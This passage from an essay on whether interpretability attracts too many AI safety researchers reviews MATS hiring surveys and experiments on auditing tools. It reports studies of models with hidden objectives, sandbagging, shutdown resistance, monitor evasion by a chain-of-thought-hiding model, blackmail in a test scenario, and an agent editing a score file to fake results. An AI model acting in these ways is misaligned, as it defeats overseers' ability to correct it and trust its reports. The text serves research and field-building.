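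But an area can also score badly because its problems are very difficult, even if almost nobody is working on them. The ratings can't separate the two explanations. They also measure how strongly respondents agree that progress would be significant, not how much progress they expect. An area's need for money can differ from its need for people. It might need computing power more than another graduate, or have funding for a post that nobody suitable can fill.

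### The kinds of people employers lack

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. (The lead author goes by yams.) Ryan Kidd of MATS, a co-author, later told the podcast Into AI Safety that the interviewees were leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety labs. The report describes a broader sample that includes funders, social scientists and policy experts. The interviews lasted 30 minutes to two hours, and MATS promised anonymity, so the report gives a general picture without attributing views to anyone.

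The report sorts researchers into three types:

- Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new research directions. One example is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.
- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and decide what to try next. Nanda and Chris Olah are both examples.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are most valuable for managing people and projects or communicating the work.

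Safety teams at the big AI companies most wanted iterators, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff and the funders of independent researchers. The funders already saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more of them to work on established directions. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers, especially as they approached 20 staff. Few employers were looking for connectors, partly because a small organisation usually already has one, whose ideas it formed around.

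None of this favours a particular field, since an employer who wants an iterator might want one for interpretability, control or evaluations. Interviews with existing organisations can also understate the need for some kinds of people. A commenter called Jamie wrote that asking these organisations how many connectors they need is "a bit like asking a company how many CEOs they want". Interviews can understate the needs of neglected fields too. If only two organisations work on a problem, an interviewer will find at most two sets of hiring managers to say that it needs more people, however great the need.

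### Whether interpretability could absorb more people

Another commenter doubted that employers' needs were a good guide to impact. The commenter argued that if 100 people already do interpretability research, they will be finding most of the easy results, and each additional iterator will help less. Adding more might still be worthwhile if very capable AI is close and the priority is to produce usable research fast.

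One of the report's authors replied that many interviewees had asked for about 50 extra iterators, with ten amplifiers to manage them and a connector or two. The interviewees worked on varied research agendas, and the author thought each agenda could probably take more than 100 iterators given enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. The author saw a huge backlog of experiments across the field and would have raised the commenter's figure of 100 by a few orders of magnitude. Raising it by even two orders of magnitude would give 10,000, about 16 times McAleese's total for all of technical AI safety.

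Interpretability teams' desire for many more people is weak evidence against crowding. If a team leader would like 50 more people and doesn't have to give anything up to get them, that shows the fiftieth would be of some use. The commenter worried that this person would be more useful elsewhere. If control teams also want 50 more people, demand from interpretability teams doesn't settle who should get the next one.

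The author also conceded that adding more people of the same kind brings diminishing returns, and said that a mechanistic interpretability team of five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would achieve more than 30 iterators. On this view, the field has a great deal of work left but may not be able to use another junior experimenter until it finds someone to manage them.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said the team considered managers its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. It had struggled to find people who had worked in a research or engineering environment, liked managing and were enthusiastic about the team's agenda. It also badly needed research engineers, and the team member said *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of its main papers, would have been impossible without them. The same person objected that the report had overstated the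 demand for iterators at AI companies.

The author estimated that one manager creates openings for 5 to 10 more iterators. The author also guessed that MATS fellows who had worked on evaluations, demonstrations, scalable oversight or control could later become strong research engineers. So a first project in interpretability may not be the best preparation, even for a newcomer determined to join a big interpretability team.

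### What had changed by the end of 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from organisations that MATS chose using its own knowledge of the field. Most interviewees worked on the technical side. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

By then the main complaint was a lack of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even well-funded organisations hire people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire would be too damaging. Iterators were still in demand, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more routine experimental work. Organisations also expected to need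 fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

If they are right, persuading newcomers to leave interpretability will do little good where other fields have no spare supervisors either. An experienced interpretability researcher who starts supervising control projects would help more, if enough of their knowledge carries over. But Teichman doesn't break the shortage down by research area, so interpretability could have more or fewer supervisors per newcomer than control does.

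The forecasts deserve some caution too. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but that the emphasis was shifting and AI companies now wanted iterators with some of a connector's judgment.

Meanwhile, more people are coming into the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to move into AI safety. Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article in the same series, so they are probably keener than the average career changer. Some of them may eventually ease the shortage of managers, since MATS found in 2024 that organisations often succeeded in hiring amplifiers with little background in AI safety.

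### How many respondents worked on interpretability

People tend to think well of their own field, so a sample with many interpretability researchers would overstate support for interpretability. McLean names his interviewees, and at least two of the 17, Nanda and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had published research on mechanistic interpretability. If both were among its six supporters, the other respondents gave it four votes, the same number as evaluations and governance each received. Some supporters of those fields may also have worked in them, and McLean doesn't list who voted for what. The MATS interviewees are anonymous, so even this rough check is impossible for them.

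O'Brien and colleagues' survey was also anonymous, but judging by the number of ratings, interpretability researchers don't seem to have dominated it. No more than eight of the 53 respondents (15%) rated any one area in the interpretability category, while 16 rated one area in the evaluation category. Respondents could choose several categories, so some of the eight may mainly have worked on something else.

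The bigger problem is that different people rated different fields. Respondents who chose only interpretability didn't have to judge whether control was a better use of $10 million, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own areas. If respondents did, the scores for every field are too high. The lukewarm result for feature and circuit analysis is more striking because it came from people who had picked interpretability as a subject they knew.

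## What experiments show about interpretability's usefulness

In most of the comparisons below, a simpler method matched or beat the interpretability tool. Sparse autoencoders have the weakest record, while probes have done very well. The case for studying models' internals grew stronger in 2026, when one leading model's chain of thought became harder to monitor and Anthropic found a way to read some intermediate steps that its models don't write down. But these experiments test methods, so they can't measure how much one more researcher would add.

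### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game". They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with a range of tools, and three of them identified the objective. So an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools led to the successes. Searching the model's training data by meaning was also a good baseline.

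People who already know the answer can't replay the game, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All of them then had either milder or tougher training against confessing.

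The agent could always chat with the model, and in each condition it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool succeeded in 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It has a second language model write many varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

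Five tools used the internals. They were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which turns intermediate activations into word predictions), activation oracles (language models that describe activations in words) and two kinds of steering, which adds a pattern to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. Their average effect depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour:

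| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success rate from the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Roughly none |
| Documents | Tougher | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Tougher | Down 3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. Honesty steering caused much of the loss. It cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. The other four tools averaged about 3 points better than chat alone, compared with 22.5 points for the best black-box tool.

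Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. In one of the models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

The weak results are partly due to the auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A better agent might have used the clue. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training can leave unusually readable traces in a model, so the tools could do worse on faults that arise accidentally.

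Black-box methods have also failed. In another auditing game, which Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they had practical uses. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing them on detecting harmful requests, including ones that use jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. They chose this task because they thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to generalise better than an ordinary probe, which can pick up accidental patterns.

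The target model was Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets with other jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, for example in a request to repeat it in capital letters. The team scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

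The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new prompts. A detector that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Its AUROC on the new prompts was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the autoencoder had discarded information the task needed.

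The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because they helped the team find a flaw in the data, and fixing it presumably helped the probe too. One of the best-performing features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the data included questions. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, found that simple alternatives could also detect accidental patterns. It tested sparse autoencoders in conditions where probing is difficult, and they didn't consistently beat the baselines there either.

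Subhash and Josh, two trainees in Nanda's MATS stream, led that study. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the baselines, but promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results wouldn't have been enough to make them change direction, but that several parallel studies, including Subhash and Josh's, had similar findings. Smith and colleagues moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

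*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why sparse autoencoders disappoint. It tested four leading designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while splitting them into the wrong features.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts people already know but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits DeepMind's experience, in which the method was poor at detecting harmful intent but good at noticing the question marks.

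Whether any of this counts against interpretability depends on how broadly one defines it. Pragmatists like Nanda count probes as interpretability, so for them the experiment was a success for the field, because a detector that needs little compute worked almost perfectly. It was a setback for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's concepts. Under either definition, it is a better argument for moving people between parts of interpretability than for moving them out of it.

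### A puzzle solved without looking inside

The same DeepMind team later investigated a question about a model's motives without using activations. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes how the team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model works through a series of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. The third problem comes with a warning that the next use of the command will shut the machine down. If the model allows the shutdown, it can't submit its answers.

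The researchers read the chain of thought just after the warning. When the model had been told in advance to allow a shutdown and still didn't comply, its reasoning always said that it needed to finish the main task, or at least save its progress. They suspected that the instructions were ambiguous about which order came first, so they changed the instructions and ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

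| What the model was told | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |

These rates use a strict definition of non-compliance that includes even looking at a file first. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each. When the shutdown order came after the model had submitted its answers, all three models always complied.

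The team concluded that this test provides little evidence of a survival drive. The test doesn't rule one out, though. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, also found that the wording matters a great deal. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message.

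A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the team had overlooked the main worry, which is that an AI will work out that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. In the commenter's view, a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning this way. The commenter added that explicit instructions can override such reasoning in one case, but nobody can list every case in advance. A team member replied that trying to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to avoid shutdown, and that the first was enough to explain the results.

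The investigation bears on the question of talent because it required careful reading and well-chosen changes to a prompt, skills that someone in evaluations or control could also have. It also required a model that wrote down its reasons.

### If the chain of thought stops being readable

That second condition is becoming less secure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and says that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall, but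 it concluded that researchers need ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought.

Future model designs could make this worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its calculation through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until no human could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

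This weakens the argument that reading what a model writes is enough, without examining its internals. But interpretability isn't the only alternative, since the best tools in AuditBench don't rely on an honest chain of thought either.

Anthropic has one candidate for a replacement. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's activations into words that it is disposed to write later. It works as follows:

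1. Take the activations h at some layer and measure how a small change in them would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current token and all later ones.
2. Average this effect over many positions in 1,000 varied prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h, for that layer.
3. To read a new set of activations, multiply them by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for each word.
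4. Sort the words by score and read the top of the list.

The averaging removes whatever is specific to one prompt. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on the list partway through the calculation, though neither the question nor the answer contains it. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, which shows that the model uses that step.

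Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes some uses of interpretability in safety testing. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but before it wrote anything, the J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When researchers switched off the patterns linked to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

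This is the most persuasive of the 2026 results, as long as switching off the patterns didn't damage the model's judgment in some other way. Black-box tests can show that a model behaves well, but they offer no comparable way to remove the model's suspicion that the situation is staged. Nanda had suggested using interpretability this way.

The J-lens added less in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared on the lens as it typed the false values. Anyone who checked the file could have found the edit without the lens. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

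Better tools haven't made audits reliable either. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its pre-release auditing had given it no warning of misalignment that severe. Any part of the audit could have been at fault, so this doesn't show that interpretability failed. Anthropic has since added tests, including a behavioural one that uses a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

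### The argument over the track record

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the record already justifies spending less on mechanistic interpretability. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they review more than a decade of methods that caused excitement and then ran into problems. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some barely changed when researchers filled layers of the model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but its explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

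Hendrycks and Hiscott think this keeps happening because leading models are too complex for a person to understand in full. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could explain the model, nobody would have needed such a large one. They argue that any explanation short enough to understand must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules.

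Their alternative, representation engineering, looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge. Representation engineering also reads and edits activations, as probes and steering do, so someone who defines interpretability broadly could accept most of the critique and conclude that the field should do more representation engineering.

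Replying to sceptics in general, Potts thinks a neural network should be easier to understand than a living thing, because people built it and can inspect all of it. He also says the research has produced results. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for a rival type of language model, and other findings improved image models. But these are gains in capability, and he concedes that he has no comparable success story for safety.

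Potts's example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. If his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

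Segerie went further in 2023, claiming in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". In a review about a year and a half later, he still thought this was basically right, though he was less sure it would stay true. He couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat more traditional ones at a practical goal on a realistic task. He also pointed out that the first major demonstrations of AI deception had come from prompting and behavioural tests.

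But he took back other parts of the post. He now thought he had probably been wrong that publishing useful interpretability would be too dangerous, and that he should have given more credit to the indirect benefits of understanding models. He also thought it had been a little too strong to call detecting deception "out of reach". Most of his new optimism came from sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. Negative results on sparse autoencoders weakened one of these two reasons within months, though probes have held up better.

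Ngo rejects this way of judging the field. In his comment on the original post, he compared it to asking Galileo to justify astronomy by its practical uses. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing basic research too early, but it is less helpful to a newcomer choosing between fields, because the same defense could be made for many lines of research that have no results yet.

### When software can do the junior work

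*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by having them try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their scores. A separate program did the scoring, and the improvements generalised to a hidden benchmark for all ten faults.

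The researchers also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. At about $4 an hour each in model use, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the computing for training, while a human proposal cost up to $1,200 at $150 an hour.

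The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents saw their scores and tried again, and their reported score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human proposals closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and the agents' advantage over the best of them was only 20%.

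In another comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. This result is more worrying for junior researchers, because if experienced researchers' ideas add nothing at this stage, a newcomer's probably won't either.

This lowers the value of trying variations on known methods to see which scores best on a benchmark. Many first projects look like that, in interpretability and elsewhere. Someone who trains slightly better sparse autoencoders could face this competition, but so could someone who leaves interpretability to work on jailbreaks, so the study doesn't favour one field over another.

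Chen and colleagues expect people to remain important in choosing and building the benchmarks and refining the agents' findings. They contrast their task with scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. Even there, Anthropic reported in an earlier study, published in 2026, that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. For newcomers, whether a project has an automatic score probably matters more than its field.

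People still have to check the work. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts. It caught them largely because the agents tended to reveal them in their reasoning. If later models' reasoning is as hard to monitor as Astra's, supervising automated researchers will become another use for tools that read models' internals. The agents already used one such tool themselves to reduce sycophancy, steering a model's activations so that it would write better training examples.

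### From a method's record to the next person's value

An average can overstate or understate what one more researcher would contribute. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, interpretability researchers add an average of 4.8 units of value each, but the next one adds only 1, so a good record for the field would overstate what a newcomer can contribute.

A poor experimental record can understate the usefulness of interpretability research, because negative results can free researchers for other work. Suppose 40 people are working on a method that will never be much use, and a six-month project by two trainees leads half of them to stop a year earlier than they otherwise would. The project takes one person-year and frees 20 person-years. Subhash and Josh's negative result may have had some value of this kind, since DeepMind's team counted it among their reasons for changing direction.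 The next such result would add less, because fewer people would be left to persuade.

Improving a disappointing method may also take people with different skills. In AuditBench, plain text completion did no better than chat, and the agent left it unused in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Text completion became the best tool once a second model wrote the prompts automatically. Tools that read a model's internals might improve in a similar way, and making them usable is mainly a job for software engineers. The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed also favoured this kind of work.

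The value of more research also depends on how soon the alternatives might fail. Suppose tools that read internals matter only if behavioural tests and chain-of-thought monitoring both stop working. If news like OpenAI's raises the chance of that from 10% to 30%, the expected value of having good tools triples. Adding a researcher also becomes three times as valuable, but only if that person would raise the chance of getting good tools by the same amount whether the chance of failure is 10% or 30%. None of these experiments measured how much an extra researcher helps.

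A training programme could partly measure whether a new trainee is more useful in interpretability or in black-box testing. The AuditBench models are public, so the programme could form several small teams to audit them and add one newcomer to each, chosen at random to be someone who had just spent a month on interpretability or on black-box testing. The difference in how many hidden behaviours the two kinds of team found would estimate how much more one kind of trainee adds to an audit than the other.

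## How training programmes and mentors have responded

Interpretability featured in 52% of the talks at the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 round. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, announced a shift away from "such a large interpretability dominance". MATS planned to reduce mechanistic interpretability's share of its research and increase the share for evaluations, scalable oversight and control. It also planned to support governance mentors and set up an advisory board of senior people in AI safety to help choose mentors.

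### Why MATS thought its choice of mentors mattered

MATS had about 60 fellows in a round and estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, so one round equalled about 12% of the field. Drew and colleagues worried that if too many mentors shared a research style, MATS might unintentionally steer the field. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some work would still be useful if other agendas failed.

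They also argued that a mentor's value depends on who the other mentors are. An eighth interpretability mentor may add less than a first control mentor, even if both are equally good. A professor with a steady supply of PhD students may gain little from MATS, so MATS considered what mentors would do without it.

A single round can't change the field much, because cutting interpretability from 44% to 35% of 63 fellows moves about six people, or roughly 1% of the 500. To change the field's make-up, MATS would have to maintain the lower share for several rounds, and the fellows would have to stay in the areas where they started. Nanda commented under the retrospective that, in his experience, fellows often, but not always, want to stay in the same area.

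MATS has more influence now. In 2026 it moved to three rounds a year, and its summer round had 120 fellows. If all three rounds were that large, the same nine-point cut would move about 32 people a year, roughly a quarter of the 122 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted in interpretability in 2025.

A programme's research doesn't automatically become more varied when it takes on less interpretability. In summer 2023, when MATS had more projects on evaluations or demonstrations than on mechanistic interpretability, a commenter complained to MATS that it was favouring projects with clear feedback over more speculative and neglected ones. MATS disagreed, and replied that it was then mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, which works on systems built with roughly today's methods. Moving from interpretability to evaluations would not address the commenter's concerns.

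### The search for governance mentors

A commenter on the retrospective thought MATS still gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. The commenter pointed to ERA, a fellowship that planned to have two-thirds of its fellows working on governance or technical governance. The commenter also argued that MATS can't treat a cohort's interests as fixed, because it chooses both its mentors and its fellows.

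MATS replied that it had been trying to recruit governance mentors for over a year:

| MATS round | What MATS did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | Supported two governance mentors and offered support to several more | Neither of the two took fellows beyond the training phase |
| Summer 2023 | Approached seven people | One was interested |
| Winter 2023–24 | Tried again | Little success |
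| Summer 2024 | Approached 25 people and asked them to tell others | Seven more people expressed interest, and four became mentors |

(MATS made the last of these attempts for the following winter's round as well. Its figure of four leaves out two mentors who worked mainly on value alignment.)

MATS said that money wasn't the obstacle to recruiting more governance mentors. It thought that other fellowships were already making good use of the available mentors, and that some researchers might not want to be associated with alignment or with Berkeley's rationalist scene. If other fellowships were already using these mentors well, recruiting harder would partly have moved mentors between programmes, with little benefit to newcomers overall.

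### What changed in later rounds

The mix of mentors changed in summer 2024, but not because MATS cut interpretability. In *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a talk for ALIGN Japan, Kidd listed 39 mentors or pairs of mentors for that round. Interpretability had 13 of them (33%), oversight and control 8, evaluations 8 and governance 4. The other six worked on smaller areas such as cooperation between AI systems.

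Eight of the 13 interpretability entries include someone who had mentored the previous winter, and the other five were new. In oversight and control, only two of the eight do. So MATS lowered interpretability's share mostly by growing other areas faster. MATS had promised "Fewer Mechanistic Interpretability Mentors" in the retrospective, but by one mentor's narrower count the number rose from about 8 to 11.

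This approach may have been sensible. Dropping good interpretability mentors would have freed places for other fields only if those fields had mentors ready to use them, and MATS was struggling to find some of those mentors.

Kidd, who co-directs MATS, also supported many kinds of work because the priorities depend on how AI development goes. If private companies build AGI, he thought the priorities would be governance, evaluations, information security and the companies' own safety teams. If governments take over its development, he would add international coalition-building and open-source alignment research. If progress stalls, there would be time for "provably safe AI" as well. He didn't list interpretability separately for any of these futures, though company safety teams do a lot of it.

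MATS also followed through on its plan for advisers. From winter 2024–25, it used a "chain of trust" in which MATS chooses advisers, the advisers choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. MATS staff oversee each step but don't have to be experts in every branch of AI safety. The choice of mentors now depends less on a few people at MATS, but this won't necessarily reduce interpretability's share, because senior researchers who think highly of interpretability may recommend more of it.

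MATS has tried to guard against a narrow selection. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it uses a "research diversity metric" when choosing mentors. It also has far more mentors to choose from. It accepted 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, compared with all of them in summer 2022. It is unclear whether this has kept interpretability's share near the 35% planned for 2024.

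By 2026 MATS had seven tracks, including policy and governance, systems security, and strategy and forecasting. That autumn it added biosecurity and a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. These tracks probably attract people who would never have applied to do interpretability, so they could make MATS more varied without moving anyone out of interpretability. The $8,000 a month that MATS gives each fellow for compute may matter more to people who are undecided, because it makes it easier to choose research that needs more computing power than a typical interpretability project.

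### ML4Good and ARENA

Segerie responded to his worry about steering ML4Good students partly by publishing it, along with a list of other directions. ML4Good now has a separate governance and strategy track, which participants can choose before they arrive. Segerie wanted this kind of change, but the organisers may have had other reasons for it.

ARENA's current syllabus looks fairly balanced compared with the projects of June 2023, nearly all of which were on interpretability. But if the organiser of that round was right about the influence of the researchers that participants met, a week of lessons on evaluations may do little to change what they choose, since they may still spend their lunches with interpretability researchers.

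### Nanda's advice and his recruiting

Nanda tells people with no particular fit for interpretability to choose a more neglected field, as his former fellow Cody Rushing did. Yet Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows at MATS, wants to take more, and writes guides for people who want to enter interpretability.

His advice is compatible with his mentoring because it is for people who would be about as good in another field, while his MATS stream selects a few people after a demanding entrance test and several weeks of training. Not all of his fellows study a model's internals. The stream also covers reading a model's chain of thought, editing it to see what happens, and fixing weak points in other areas of safety, so some fellows may do work that looks more like evaluations.

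His advice is harder to reconcile with the guides. He believes that weaker teaching materials put people off newer fields such as control. If so, better guides to interpretability make the problem worse. They also reach many readers whose fit for the field he will never judge. He can reasonably answer that the skills carry over and that somebody should write equally good guides to control. Until somebody does, the guides probably add to the imbalance he complains about.

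People whom Nanda rejects don't always move to another field, either. Arthur Conmy, whose own MATS stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, planned to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda had no room for. This is good for those applicants, but it gives them another way to stay in interpretability.

### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's team went further in late 2025 and changed its view of what interpretability researchers should do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Progress on that work, including the team's own, had been disappointing, particularly on sparse autoencoders. The team now wanted more interpretability researchers, in companies and universities, to work directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well.

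The team asks researchers to start with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help if achieved, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. Nobody can experiment on future models, so researchers also need a "proxy task", a measurable goal they can attempt on today's models. It recommends then trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and developing something more complicated only if those fail.

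Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang's project at MATS, which the team supervised, went roughly like this:

1. They wanted better control over what a model learns from fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts it to a purpose.
2. Sometimes every example in the training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For instance, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training.
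3. For their proxy task, they took data in which 100% of the examples had such a cue and tried to stop the model from learning it, without changing the data.
4. After several methods and datasets had failed, they found that they could do this by removing the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

A researcher can also begin with curiosity and look for a proxy task later. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also at MATS, compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The main differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The base model was decent at reconsidering once someone had written "Wait" for it. So they used the base model to generate the answers and the reasoning model only to signal when to go back, which recovered a substantial part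 of the reasoning model's performance.

The team suggests limiting this sort of exploration to about two weeks, with at most one extension if researchers have not found a proxy task. It often recommends that early-career researchers set a tentative proxy task from the start, because open-ended exploration takes more judgment. It also holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, since the results may not apply to leading models. This higher standard makes it harder for beginners, who often start with small models because they are cheap. But prompting and reading chains of thought need little computing power, so newcomers can do pragmatic work without a company's resources.

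### Moving people without moving them out of the field

Google DeepMind says that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to neglected problems outside traditional interpretability. Its main example is an Anthropic project on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it detected that they were tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern linked to being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had found this pattern by comparing activations from just two prompts. The DeepMind researchers argue that people with interpretability skills were the right ones for this project, even though its main result was a better evaluation rather than an explanation of the model.

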